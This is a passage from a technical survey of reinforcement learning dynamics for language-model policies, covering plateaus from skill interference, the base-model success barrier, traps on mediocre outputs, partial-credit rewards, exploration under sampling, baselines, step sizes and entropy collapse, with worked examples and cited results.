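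rate of growth of p = 2p²(1 − p)² − p(1 − p) · q(1 − q)

and the same formula with p and q swapped gives the growth of q. The first term is what the policy learns from its successes in this situation. The second is the harm done through the shared parameter by learning the other one.

If p is 10% and q is 30%, q grows at a rate of 0.069 while p falls at a rate of 0.0027, so the policy gets better at the skill it already does fairly well and worse at the other. Once q is close to 100%, the second term disappears, but p has to recover from a lower value. The formula is then the same as in the earlier two-output example, so the further p has dropped, the longer it takes to recover.

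Schaul and colleagues identify two conditions for these plateaus. Learning one skill must interfere with another, and how much the policy learns about a skill must depend on how well it already performs that skill. In their simulations, the long plateaus disappeared when each skill had its own network, which removes the interference. They also disappeared under supervised learning or when the training actions came from a uniformly random policy, because the learning signal no longer depended on the policy's success. With eight interfering skills, the learning curves looked like staircases, and each plateau was much longer than the one before.

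In Huang and colleagues' task, by contrast, all lengths require the same pattern of attention, so learning short problems helps with long ones. Schaul and colleagues use the angle between the gradients for two skills to measure whether learning one helps or hinders the other. An easier skill helps with a harder one when their gradients point in similar directions and hinders it when they point in opposing directions.

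A curriculum chooses the training tasks as a run proceeds. Schaul and colleagues warn that a curriculum favouring tasks on which the policy has recently made progress can widen the lead of the dominant skill. They suggest tracking each skill separately where possible and looking at individual runs, since averaging several runs can hide plateaus that occur at different times. They note that plateaus are far from universal in reinforcement learning, even on complex tasks.

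### The base model barrier

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) show in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* that how far training can go on rewards for final answers alone depends on the *base model*, the policy before reinforcement learning. In their setting, each prompt has exactly one correct response, a sequence of N tokens with k options for each, and only that response earns a reward. Training adjusts only the last layer of the network. They also assume a margin γ, meaning that some setting of this layer scores every correct next token at least γ above the alternatives, provided the tokens before it are correct.

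For prompts on which the base model gives the correct response with probability at least α, a variant of policy gradient can reduce the error to ε with a number of reward checks on the order of

(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

ignoring logarithmic factors. The cost is manageable when α is 1% but hopeless when the base model does no better than choosing tokens at random, because α is then 1/k^N.

The error over all prompts depends on how the base model's successes are distributed. Suppose k = 10 and N = 20, and the base model succeeds 1% of the time on nine-tenths of the prompts but is no better than random on the rest. Reducing the overall error to 15% takes on the order of 100/γ² checks, because the policy can fail on all the remaining prompts and still meet that target. Reducing it to 5% can take on the order of 10^20/γ², because the policy must then solve some of them. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu call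 the quantity that determines this increase the *likelihood quantile*. For a target error ε, it is roughly the success probability that the base model reaches on all but a fraction ε of prompts.

They prove that, for some tasks, no algorithm that learns from these checks can do much better, so the barrier isn't specific to policy gradients. Better supervised training beforehand doesn't remove it in the worst case either. The likelihood quantile can stay at the level of random guessing when there are too few labelled examples, and by the time there are enough to guarantee that it rises, supervised training has already brought the error down to about ε, which leaves little for reinforcement learning to add.

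### Rare successes and hopeless starts

Sun and colleagues' result, in which a policy went from no observed successes to nearly 100%, may be consistent with the barrier, because a success rate too low to observe can still be far higher than random guessing. If none of 12,800 attempts succeeds, the average success rate is probably below about 0.023%, but it could be 0.01%, one in a million, or far less. Sun and colleagues sampled 768 answers per training step, 16 for each of 48 prompts. At 0.01%, a correct answer would appear about every 13 steps, and at one in a million about every 1,300. A run of 1,000 steps could therefore start improving or never improve, depending on a difference that the test with 128 attempts can't detect.

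The successful experiments also changed conditions that the theorem holds fixed. Sun and colleagues temporarily used a reward that didn't require a complete solution, and Prakash and Buvanesh added problems that the policy could already solve. In both cases, the policy was more likely to solve the hard problems by the time the all-or-nothing reward on those problems began to affect training. The lower bound also shows only that some tasks are exponentially hard. The graph task was evidently not one of them, because practice on small graphs carried over to larger ones.

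Huang and colleagues' theory is consistent with both sides. When the policy trains only on long problems, the initial gradient is exponentially small in the length, much as the barrier would suggest. Adding short problems lets the policy master the longest ones in a number of updates that grows only polynomially with d, and small gaps between problem lengths reduce that number further.

Their model also shows why a nonzero success rate isn't always a good sign. With 96 possible states, an untrained policy guesses the final state correctly about 1% of the time, so about 8% of groups of eight attempts would contain a success. On long problems, almost none of these successes come from the right sequence of steps, and their effects nearly cancel out on average. A better sign is how often the policy succeeds by a method that training can usefully reinforce.

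These results don't settle whether reinforcement learning gave Sun and colleagues' policy a new ability or amplified one it already had at a very low probability. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's comparison of Qwen3-8B with its base model on mathematics problems suggests a limit to what training can do. Qwen3-8B had a higher likelihood quantile than the base model over much of the range, but on the hardest part of the test the estimated quantile was zero for both.

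### Scores for individual steps

Rewarding each correct step would, in principle, avoid the need for exponentially many guesses. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu consider a checker that indicates after every token whether the response is still correct. The policy can then find the right response one token at a time instead of guessing it all at once. With 20 tokens and 10 options for each, that takes at most about 200 guesses instead of up to 10^20. Under the same margin assumption, the number of reward checks needed falls to the order of (Nk + 1/ε)/γ², again ignoring logarithmic factors.

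This result requires a checker that never makes a mistake, and few real tasks have one. Developers can estimate the value of a step from how often the policy succeeds after taking it, but this doesn't work when the policy never succeeds. They can also train a model to score steps, but those scores are another proxy reward with its own errors.

*VeriGate* (2026) limits the influence of step-level scores by using them only when the verifier gives no signal. When these scores were the only reward, the policy's score rose but its correctness barely changed.

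Restricting the scores in this way protects the policy least at the start of training, when it rarely succeeds and the verifier has the fewest chances to correct the scores' mistakes. If the scores are used only when all eight answers in a group fail, they determine about 92% of the updates at a success rate of 1%, but only about 0.4% at a success rate of 50%.

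## Why a policy can settle on mediocre outputs

A policy that rarely produces the best output can also stall because it often produces one that is only fairly good. Training pushes up the probability of the common output much more strongly than that of the rare one. As the common output becomes more likely, every other output, including the best, becomes less likely. This can happen even with exact gradients and a perfectly accurate reward.

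### A common output and a better rare one

Suppose a policy has 82 possible outputs, each with its own logit. One is the best, one is mediocre, and the other eighty are bad. The expected reward is

V = 0.01 · 1 + 0.19 · 0.8 + 0.80 · (−1) = −0.638

The logit rule then gives these rates of growth at the start of training.

| Output | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Growth of its logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
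| Best | 1% | 1 | 1.638 | 0.0164 |
| Mediocre | 19% | 0.8 | 1.438 | 0.2732 |
| Each of the 80 bad ones | 1% | −1 | −0.362 | −0.0036 |

The best output has the largest advantage, but the policy produces the mediocre output 19 times as often, so the mediocre output's logit grows about 17 times as fast.

An output can lose probability even while its logit grows. Probabilities add up to 1, so an output gains probability only if its logit grows faster than average, where the average weights each output by its probability. Here the average growth rate is 0.049, nearly all of it from the mediocre output. The best output's logit grows at only 0.016, so its probability initially falls by about 3% per unit of time.

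If the reward instead wrongly gives the mediocre output −1, the same as the bad ones, V drops to −0.98 and only the best output has a positive advantage. Its logit grows at a rate of 0.0198 while all the others fall, so it gains probability from the start.

The next table shows both runs in continuous time. Its ground truth rewards use the original values, in which the mediocre output is worth 0.8.

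| Time | Best output, accurate reward | Ground truth reward | Best output, mediocre output scored −1 | Ground truth reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | −0.64 | 1% | −0.64 |
| 10 | 0.16% | 0.59 | 1.3% | −0.64 |
| 60 | 0.015% | 0.78 | 92% | 0.85 |

The run with the accurate reward looks far better for most of this period, because its policy quickly replaces bad outputs with the mediocre one. The run with the wrong reward overtakes it only after about 58 units of time. A developer who compared the two runs at time 50 would choose the accurate reward, even though that policy will plateau at 0.8 for a very long time.

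### How long the plateau lasts

The policy leaves the plateau once the best output's logit grows faster than the mediocre one's. Let a be the probability of the best output and b the total probability of the bad ones. When the mediocre output has nearly all the probability, its logit grows at about 1.8b − 0.2a and the best output's at about 0.2a, so the best output starts to catch up when a is more than about 4.5 times b. At the start of the example, a is one eightieth of b.

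As the mediocre output comes to dominate, a and b shrink at nearly the same relative rate, so their ratio changes slowly, especially when there are many bad outputs. Each bad logit is pushed down in proportion to that output's own probability, so eighty rare bad outputs are pushed down much more slowly than a single common one.

If one bad output had the whole 80% probability, the best output's probability would fall to about 0.06% and then recover, reaching 50% after about 10,000 units of time. With eighty bad outputs, the same rule gives a low point of roughly 10^−75 and a recovery time on the order of 10^76 units. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds a probability that small to zero.

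Mei, Xiao and colleagues demonstrated a milder case with three outputs with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. From starting probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94%, the policy was close to the optimum after 100 updates. When the best output instead started at 1% and the second-best at 5%, the policy took more than 7,000 updates to escape the second-best output. Both policies started with similar expected rewards, so the initial reward was little help in predicting which would train faster.

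Sampling actions can prolong a plateau. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) describes a task with 85 states, each with four actions worth 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. The policy started with a probability of 31% for each suboptimal action and 7% for the best one. When trained on sampled actions, it stayed on a plateau for about 7 million updates because it hardly ever tried the best action in the first state.

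### What the theorem guarantees

Shang and colleagues prove that a mediocre output can delay training for an arbitrarily long time. Their theorem compares two runs from the same starting policy, one trained on the ground truth reward and the other on a proxy that differs only in giving the mediocre output the same low reward as the bad ones. Both runs use exact gradients in continuous time, and the outputs have *orthonormal* features, so changing one output's logit leaves the others unchanged.

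The theorem also makes assumptions about the rewards and the starting policy:

- The best and mediocre outputs have positive rewards, and all the bad outputs share one reward of zero or less.
- The bad outputs' total probability is between 5% and 10% of the mediocre output's reward.
- The best output's initial probability, p, is below a threshold that depends on the rewards.

With rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the theorem applies only if the bad outputs start with a total probability of 4% to 8% and p is below about one in a million. The mediocre output must therefore start at 92% or more, so the theorem does not cover the worked example, where that output starts at 19%. The theorem covers a policy that already strongly favours the mediocre output and comes to produce it almost every time.

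Suppose we want the expected ground truth reward to be within ε of the maximum, where ε is smaller than the gap between the best and mediocre rewards. Training on the ground truth reward then takes time at least on the order of p^(−14/13), while training on the altered reward takes at most on the order of p^(−1).

For the slower run, Shang and colleagues first show that the best output's probability keeps falling until the mediocre output's probability is within about p^(14/13) of 1. They then show that the length of the gradient is at most a constant times the combined probability of all the other outputs. By then the gradient is therefore also of order p^(14/13), so moving away from the mediocre output takes time of at least order 1/p^(14/13). In the faster run, the mediocre output never has a positive advantage, so the best output's probability grows throughout. It grows at a rate of at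 least a constant times its square, which gives the bound of order 1/p.

The difference between the two bounds grows without limit as p shrinks, but their ratio is only p^(−1/13). Ignoring constants, when p is one in a million, the bound is 2.9 million for the slow run and 1 million for the fast one. The ratio doesn't reach 10 until p falls to 10^(−13). So "arbitrarily long" describes the extra time. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the slow run takes many times as long at realistic values of p.

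The constants weaken the guarantee further. With the rewards above and ε = 0.1, the lower bound for the slow run is about 0.0002 · p^(−14/13), and the upper bound for the fast run is about 200/p. The lower bound exceeds the upper bound only when p is below about 10^(−78).

The real delay can be much longer than the theorem's lower bound. With a single bad output, the logit rule gives a delay of order 1/p², and more bad outputs lengthen it. The example is therefore a better guide than the bound to how serious the trap can be.

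### When a wrong reward helps

Shang and colleagues call the proxy reward's error a *beneficial error* because training on the proxy raises the ground truth reward to a high level sooner than training on the ground truth reward itself. Such an error can help when the mediocre output scores above the policy's initial average and the policy produces it more often than the best output. The proxy still ranks the best output first, so the optimal output is the same under both rewards.

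The opposite mistake, giving a mediocre reward to an output that is actually bad, is harmful because the policy can get stuck on that output even though the proxy rewards the best output more. This delay is separate from the problem of a proxy whose highest-scoring output is bad, because the stuck policy isn't maximising the proxy. Other errors, such as those on outputs the policy almost never produces, hardly matter.

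The helpful error also lowers the initial reward variance. In the worked example, the variance is 0.52 under the accurate reward and 0.04 under the altered one, yet the altered reward trains the policy much faster overall. Under the accurate reward, the variance collapses as the policy concentrates on the mediocre output. High initial variance therefore doesn't guarantee that the policy will keep improving.

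A developer who can identify mediocre outputs and knows that the policy can reach better ones might deliberately lower the rewards for the mediocre ones. If the policy can't reach anything better in the time available, lowering those rewards only prevents the improvement it could have made.

### Similarity between outputs

Shang and colleagues ran simulations with rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, exact gradients and orthonormal features. With the mediocre output's reward at 0.8, the policy first concentrated on that output and then stalled, but it moved directly to the best output when they lowered the mediocre output's reward to −1. The gap between the two runs widened as they lowered the best output's initial probability. They saw similar trends with sampled gradients.

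When outputs share parameters, an update that raises the mediocre output's logit can also change the best output's logit. The best output's logit rises if the inner product between the two outputs' features is positive and falls if it is negative.

In another simulation, the policy initially gave the best output a probability of 5% and the mediocre one 50%. Shang and colleagues varied only the inner product of the outputs' features. When the features were orthogonal, the policy stalled on the mediocre output. At 135 degrees, the pull toward that output was stronger and the policy stalled for longer. At 45 degrees, the pull was weaker and the policy went on to give the best output a high probability.

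When the inner product is negative, the policy can get stuck permanently. Shang and colleagues prove that, for certain features and starting parameters, the expected reward never rises above the mediocre output's reward, even though other parameters would give the best output a probability arbitrarily close to 1. One such case has three outputs, with rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1 and starting probabilities of about 0.75%, 67% and 32%. While the mediocre output has a positive advantage, each push that raises it also lowers the best output, whose own push is never large enough to make up for this.

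When the features of the mediocre and best outputs have a positive inner product, the mediocre output can be useful. Under further conditions on the features, training on the ground truth takes time at most on the order of 1/p, the same as training without the mediocre output's reward in the orthonormal case. If the two outputs are similar enough, removing that reward keeps the policy from ever coming close to the maximum reward, because lowering the mediocre output's probability also keeps the best output's probability low. The error of removing the reward can therefore help one policy and permanently trap another, depending on how each represents the outputs.

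A short program that handles most inputs correctly might help a policy learn the complete program if both use the same method, but the policy might get stuck on the short one if it uses a shortcut that the complete program has to avoid. Measuring how similar the two programs are at the start of training may not predict which will happen, because training changes the language model's features.

### Changing the update instead of the reward

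Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, keep the reward unchanged but change how strongly each output affects the update. They observe that bad outputs keep the policy stuck on a mediocre one, because these outputs pull the average reward below the mediocre output's reward. The mediocre output then has a positive advantage, so its logit keeps growing.

Their method multiplies each output's contribution by a weight between 0 and 1:

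weight = σ(advantage · surprisal / η)

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, and η is a positive setting called the temperature. The *surprisal* is the negative logarithm of the output's probability, so it is large for rare outputs. A rare output gets a weight close to 1 if its advantage is positive and close to 0 if its advantage is negative. As η approaches zero, the weight of every output with a negative advantage also approaches zero.

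In the worked example, the mediocre output would still take the lead at first, because its logit would grow at about 0.22 and the best output's at about 0.013. The method helps later, once the mediocre output has nearly all the probability. With η close to zero, the best output starts to catch up when its probability exceeds about 4.5 times the square of the bad outputs' total probability, instead of 4.5 times the total. If the bad outputs' total is 0.1%, the required probability falls from 0.45% to 0.00045%.

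For this limiting version, Mei and Osband prove a bound on the time the policy takes either to make the best output as likely as the dominant one or to leave the region where the proof applies. They describe the bound as logarithmic in the ratio of those two probabilities, but it is also inversely proportional to the total probability of all outputs except the dominant one. In the region where the proof applies, that total is at most K times the best output's probability, p, where K is the number of outputs. The bound therefore grows at least as fast as 1/p, which is a large improvement on the ordinary method but does not establish an escape in logarithmic time.

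Mei and Osband's method escaped much sooner on the same three-output problem that took ordinary policy gradient more than 7,000 updates. Its guarantee doesn't extend to shared parameters, and they construct a case where it can stop at a suboptimal policy. When they trained a small neural network to label handwritten digits, the method still recovered from bad starts faster than ordinary policy gradient.

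### When partial credit backfires

Developers often deliberately give outputs a mediocre reward through partial credit. *ImpRIF* (2026), which trains models to follow complex instructions, sets the reward for a response to a single instruction to the fraction of the instruction's constraints that the response meets. If only a fully correct response is useful, the ground truth reward is 1 for full success and 0 otherwise, so partial credit gives a mediocre reward to failures.

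Shang and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO. They took ordinary prompts and added two constraints from IFBench, a collection of instructions that a program can check, such as starting the response with a verb. Every prompt in a dataset had the same pair of constraints. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise.

When the starting policy met one constraint much more often than the other, it could learn only the easier one with partial credit, but both with the all-or-nothing reward. When it met the two about equally often at the start, both rewards tended to work well.

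The two rewards can push the policy in different directions. For example, suppose that in a group of eight responses, one meets both constraints, four meet only the easy one, and three meet neither. GRPO's normalisation then gives the following advantages.

| Response | Partial credit | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Meets both | 1.89 | 2.65 |
| Meets only the easy constraint | 0.38 | −0.38 |
| Meets neither | −1.13 | −0.38 |

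Partial credit makes the four half-correct responses more likely, while the all-or-nothing reward makes them less likely. Once every response in a group meets the easy constraint, the two rewards produce the same normalised advantages. The damage from partial credit must therefore occur earlier, while half-correct responses are replacing complete failures and possibly making full successes rarer.

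The result doesn't hold for every pair of constraints. Shang and colleagues also found cases where the policy initially met one constraint much more often than the other, yet learned both quickly with partial credit. In some of these cases, it failed to learn with the all-or-nothing reward. A developer therefore can't choose between the two rewards based on the initial success rates alone.

These exceptions make sense if the policy can learn the two constraints separately. Suppose it meets the easy constraint with probability e and the hard one with probability h, independently, and each probability has its own logit. With exact gradients, the hard constraint's logit grows at 0.5 · h(1 − h) under partial credit and at e · h(1 − h) under the all-or-nothing reward. Learning the easy constraint doesn't slow progress on the hard one, and the policy learns the hard constraint faster under partial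 credit whenever e is below 50%, or five times as fast when e is 10%. A trap requires some conflict between the two constraints, for instance if the easiest way to meet one makes the other harder to meet.

*ScopeIF* (2026) warns that averaging partial scores may reward a response more for nearly meeting many constraints than for fully meeting some. It adds a jump in reward for each constraint the response fully meets, and uses partial scores only for the constraints the response violates. This makes near misses less attractive, but the policy could still settle on meeting one of two constraints, because that earns more than meeting neither.

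*Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) argues that an all-or-nothing reward gives too little signal for tasks in which a model writes and runs code over several turns. Its method gives failed attempts partial credit based on how similar their code is to the code in successful attempts from the same group. If the whole group fails, no attempt gets partial credit, so the method can help only on tasks the policy already solves sometimes.

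When full successes are too rare to sample, a policy may need partial credit to make any progress, as on Sun and colleagues' programming puzzles. But partial credit also rewarded the policy for staying with partly correct programs, until Sun and colleagues switched to an all-or-nothing reward.

### The misleading region in program search

The mediocre output acts like the nearly correct programs that misled Koenig and colleagues' search. In both cases, a better score leads to a point where further progress is slower.

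The search gets stuck because few edits lead from the misleading programs towards the solution, whereas a policy with a separate logit for each output is slow because it rarely produces the best one. Such a policy can move probability directly from the mediocre output to the best output, however many edits separate them. When the policy shares parameters across outputs, the relationship between outputs does affect learning, but it depends on the model's features rather than the number of edits between two programs.

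The search would have to accept a much worse score to return directly to a simpler program. A policy with separate logits never has to accept a lower expected reward, so the mediocre output is not a local optimum for it. With exact gradients, the policy eventually moves past that output, although the worked example shows that this can take longer than any real training run.

Changing the score can remove either kind of trap, a local optimum or a plateau. Selman and Kautz did this in a search by weighting clauses, which left the set of correct solutions unchanged. Lowering the reward for the mediocre output works similarly for a policy, and the best output still ranks first.

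## How a policy stops exploring

Exact gradients account for every output, but in practice a policy learns only from the outputs it samples, and each update changes what it will sample next. If the best output has a probability of 1%, 100 samples miss it about 37% of the time. Training then raises the probability of any mediocre output that beats the average, which takes probability away from the best one. If the best output's probability falls to 0.5%, the next 100 samples miss it about 61% of the time, and at 0.1%, about 90%.

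The sampled update is correct on average, so a few lucky early draws can also give the best output a lead. Two runs from the same starting policy can therefore end up favoring different outputs. Whether a run can recover from bad luck depends on how quickly the training method concentrates probability on the outputs it has drawn.

### When early luck becomes permanent

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, studied a policy with two outputs, a good one worth 1 and a bad one worth 0. They trained it with natural policy gradient, which always reaches the good output when the gradients are exact. When the gradients are estimated from samples, the method makes the update for a rare output larger to make up for how seldom the policy draws it. They subtracted a fixed number, called a *baseline*, from each reward. The baseline doesn't change the average update, but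 it does change the update from each draw. With a baseline of −1, even the bad output counts as +1, so the policy becomes more likely to produce the bad output each time it draws it.

Suppose the step size is 0.5 and both outputs start at 50%. One draw of the bad output lowers the good output's probability to 27%, a second to 16% and a third to 9%. After eight bad draws in a row, it is below 1%. Multiplying the probabilities of successive bad draws gives about a 24% chance that the policy never draws the good output. In their own test, also with a baseline of −1, Chung and colleagues found that 5%, 14% and 22% of runs settled on the bad output at three increasing step sizes.

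Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, explain why some methods are vulnerable to this. They suppose that the policy keeps drawing the same output, and ask how fast the probability of drawing anything else shrinks. They call this speed the method's *committal rate*. Say the probability of drawing anything else starts at 1/2. If it then shrinks to 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance of drawing nothing else in n draws is

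1/2 · 2/3 · 3/4 · ... = 1/(n + 1)

The chance of drawing the same action every time then goes to zero, so the policy eventually draws a different one. If the probability of drawing a different action instead starts at 1/2 and halves with each draw, the chance of repeating the same action every time is 1/2 · 3/4 · 7/8 · ..., which never falls below about 29%.

Plain policy gradient shrinks the alternatives' probabilities in the first way, because its updates to an output get smaller as that output approaches certainty. Natural policy gradient shrinks them exponentially when all the rewards are positive and it uses no baseline. Mei and colleagues prove that it then has a positive probability of settling on any given output, however poor. They also prove a trade-off for a broad class of methods that learn only from their own samples. Such a method can be certain to reach the best output, or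 its shortfall can shrink faster than 1/t, but not both.

*Small steps no more* (2025) proves that plain policy gradient on sampled outputs converges to the best output with probability 1 at any constant step size. The proof assumes a single choice among finitely many outputs, each with its own logit and a different average reward, and it doesn't bound how long convergence takes. In a test with four outputs, all ten runs converged quickly at step sizes of 1 and 10. After a million updates, one run in ten was still far from the optimum at a step size of 100, and three in ten were at a step size of 1,000. Unlucky samples can therefore hold plain policy gradient on a plateau for a long time, but they can trap natural policy gradient permanently.

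### Why the baseline matters

People usually subtract a baseline to reduce the noise in the updates, but Chung and colleagues show that the choice of baseline can also affect whether a policy settles on a suboptimal output. They gave a policy three outputs with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0 and starting probabilities of about 0.6%, 12% and 88%, then ran natural policy gradient 15 times with each of several baselines. The baselines 0.5 above and 0.5 below the least noisy one were equally noisy. Every run with the higher baseline reached the best output, but some runs with the lower one settled on the output with a reward of 0.7, as did some runs with the least noisy baseline.

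If the baseline is below 0.7, each draw of the second output makes that output more likely. If it is between 0.7 and 1, drawing any output makes the best one more likely. Choosing such a baseline requires knowing the two highest rewards in advance. The policy's current average reward is a more practical baseline, and every run that used it in this experiment reached the best output. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* proves that sampled natural policy gradient with this baseline converges to the best policy, with a shortfall on the order of 1/t after t updates. The noise in the updates can still grow without limit, so the baseline helps by making the policy commit less aggressively to the outputs it draws.

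RLOO and GRPO estimate this average from a group of samples, which should protect them from the worst of these failures. But while bad outputs are common, a mediocre output's reward is above the average, and a small group gives only a rough estimate of the average.

Chung and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a multi-step task, in which a policy had to cross a grid of four rooms. The goals were worth 0.3, 0.6 and 1, with the best one in the farthest room. Policies trained with lower baselines became predictable sooner and tended to get stuck. When the baseline was 1 below the least noisy one, the policies never learned to reach any goal within the time limit.

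### Steps that are too large

A large step makes bad luck harder to undo, but it can also ruin a run in which every update points in a useful direction. Suk and Duan (2026), in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, analyse this for rewards that are simply right or wrong. They define an ideal direction for changing the parameters, the *Gradient Gap*. It is the average direction that makes correct responses more likely, minus the average direction that makes incorrect ones more likely. Let J be the success rate on a prompt, η the distance an update moves the parameters, and Δ the strength of the update's agreement with the Gradient Gap. Then

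growth of ln(J/(1 − J)) ≥ Δ · η − C · η²

where C depends on how sharply the policy's probabilities respond to its parameters. The first term is the progress that the direction promises, and the second is the most that overshooting can take away. With Δ = 1 and C = 10, a step of 0.05 guarantees growth of at least 0.025, and a step of 0.1 guarantees none.

Suk and Duan prove that training makes steady progress when the step size η is at most Δ/(2C) and also below a separate cap. They also construct a problem in which a step size of at least 120 times Δ/(2C) makes the success rate fall at every update, towards zero, even though every update is aligned with the Gradient Gap. Their theorems don't cover step sizes between these two values.

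For long responses, the safe step shrinks in proportion to length and, as the success rate J approaches 1, in proportion to 1 − J. GRPO's step also shrinks with length, but it is proportional to the square root of J(1 − J). Relative to the safe step, GRPO's step is therefore about three times as large at a success rate of 90% as at 50%, and about ten times as large at 99%. Suk and Duan hypothesize that this may be why training sometimes levels off below 100%. In their GRPO runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems, accuracy rose with accumulated progress roughly as the formula predicts, which is stronger evidence for the formula than for the threshold.

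### Entropy collapse in language models

The usual measure of how much a policy still explores is its *entropy*:

H = −(the sum of π(y) · ln π(y) over all outputs y)

Entropy is zero when the policy always produces the same output. With four equally likely outputs it is 1.39, and with one output at 97% and three at 1% each it is 0.17. For a language model, researchers usually compute the entropy of each next-token distribution and average over the tokens in its responses.

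In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. Entropy dropped sharply at first and kept falling to near zero, while accuracy on test problems rose quickly and then levelled off. On average, 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates.

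Accuracy R closely followed the curve

R = −a · exp(H) + b

where a and b are constants that Cui and colleagues fitted to each set of runs. As entropy runs out, exp(H) approaches 1, so accuracy can't rise above b − a. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.5, for instance, accuracy is about 34% at an entropy of 0.5, 39% at 0.1 and 40% at zero. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point. Three different algorithms also gave the same curve for the same model, which suggests that a and b depend on the model and the data. The relation may not be universal, since Cui and colleagues note that other researchers saw different entropy patterns with other models or with samples from another policy.

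They also derive why entropy falls. If each output has its own logit, a small step of size η gives

change in H ≈ −η · Cov(ln π(y), π(y) · A(y))

where A(y) is the advantage and Cov is the covariance over the policy's outputs. Training lowers entropy when it reinforces outputs that are already common, and raises it when it reinforces rare ones. In a GRPO run with Qwen2.5-7B, the covariance stayed positive throughout, so entropy kept falling. A tiny share of tokens accounted for much of the effect. At the first step, the average contribution to the covariance was 5.65 among the top 0.02% of tokens, but only 0.003 over all tokens.

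### Keeping a policy exploring

The traditional remedy is an entropy bonus, which adds a multiple of the entropy to the objective. Cui and colleagues found it hard to tune. Coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, and 0.01 made entropy explode. A coefficient of 0.005 kept entropy stable, but accuracy was no better than without the bonus. A KL penalty towards the starting model also kept entropy stable but lowered accuracy.

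*Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) adds a capped entropy term to each token's advantage. Training treats this term as a constant, so the term gives extra weight to uncertain tokens without directly pushing entropy up. The method targets these tokens because entropy tends to be high at words that connect steps of reasoning, such as "because" and "however", and when a model checks its own work.

Another remedy is to loosen the clipping in PPO and GRPO, which normally stop raising a token's probability once it has risen by 20% since the policy drew the samples. A token at 60% can reach 72% before this happens, but a token at 1% can reach only 1.2%. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, raises the upper limit, typically to 28%. If these limits held exactly, a token would need at least 22 rounds of sampling to get from 1% to 50% under the usual limit, and 16 under DAPO's.

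Cui and colleagues compared looser clipping with their own two methods, which target the few tokens responsible for most of the entropy loss. Clip-Cov leaves a random selection of these tokens out of the update. KL-Cov penalises changes to the probabilities of the tokens with the highest covariance (the top 0.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model and the top 0.02% for the 32-billion one). The table gives average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks.

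| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with looser upper clipping | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| GRPO with Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| GRPO with KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

Looser clipping helped early in training, but the runs later became unstable and accuracy declined. On the larger model, it raised the score on the 2024 AIME problems from 21.8 to 35.6 but lowered the MATH-500 score from 84.2 to 77.2. Once entropy under plain GRPO had levelled off, entropy under KL-Cov was more than ten times as high.

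DAPO also filters out prompts whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong, so every prompt in the batch contributes to the update. This can require much more sampling on hard problems. At a success rate of 1% and with eight answers per prompt, a developer would have to try about 3,300 prompts to find 256 useful ones. Filtering doesn't prevent entropy collapse by itself. Cui and colleagues filtered prompts this way in all their runs, and entropy still fell to near zero in some of them.

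### Whether falling entropy is a problem

A policy that has learned the right answer should be certain of it, so entropy also falls when training succeeds. Entropy measures only how certain the policy is, regardless of whether the output it favors is good. With only two outputs, for example, a policy that produces the good one 1% of the time has an entropy of 0.056 nats, the same as a policy that produces it 99% of the time. Between those two points, entropy rises to a peak of 0.69 nats at 50% and then falls again.

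The fitted curve doesn't show whether low entropy limits accuracy. Any policy that improves by becoming more certain of right answers will gain accuracy as its entropy falls, and will level off when it has nothing left to learn from its training problems. Experiments that change the entropy are better evidence, but their results are mixed. KL-Cov raised both entropy and accuracy, while the entropy bonus kept entropy stable without improving accuracy. A policy can be uncertain in useless ways, for example by choosing at random between two phrasings of the same wrong answer. KL-Cov also changes which tokens training reinforces, so its benefit may not come from the higher entropy itself.

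*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) provides some evidence that part of the certainty a policy gains as it loses entropy is unjustified. In its experiments, models with more severe entropy collapse were also worse calibrated, meaning that their confidence matched their accuracy less closely. Calibration shouldn't suffer if a policy becomes certain only where it is right.

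Measuring entropy separately for each prompt would help to tell the two cases apart. Low entropy is harmless on a prompt that the policy solves, but on a prompt that it fails, low entropy leaves training few alternatives to reinforce. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance was highest on easy prompts, so much of the entropy loss may be the policy growing confident about problems it can solve. Because the parameters are shared across prompts, that confidence may carry over to problems the policy can't solve.

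### What a restart would mean for a policy

A policy with almost no entropy resembles a program search with β close to zero, which can't leave a local optimum. However, the search still tries new edits, while the policy hardly ever produces an alternative to evaluate. Training also lowers the policy's entropy, whereas β stays where the developer sets it.

Raising β lets a stuck search move again. The nearest equivalent for a policy is to sample at a higher *temperature*, a number that divides all the logits before each draw. At a temperature of 2, an alternative with a probability of 0.01% would come up about 1% of the time. Training then has to correct for samples drawn from a different distribution. Chung and colleagues prove that natural policy gradient with such a correction converges to the best output under any bounded baseline, if the lowest sampling probability shrinks more slowly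 than 1/√t. Their proof covers only a single choice, and in a response with hundreds of tokens, a higher temperature also makes mistakes more likely at every token.

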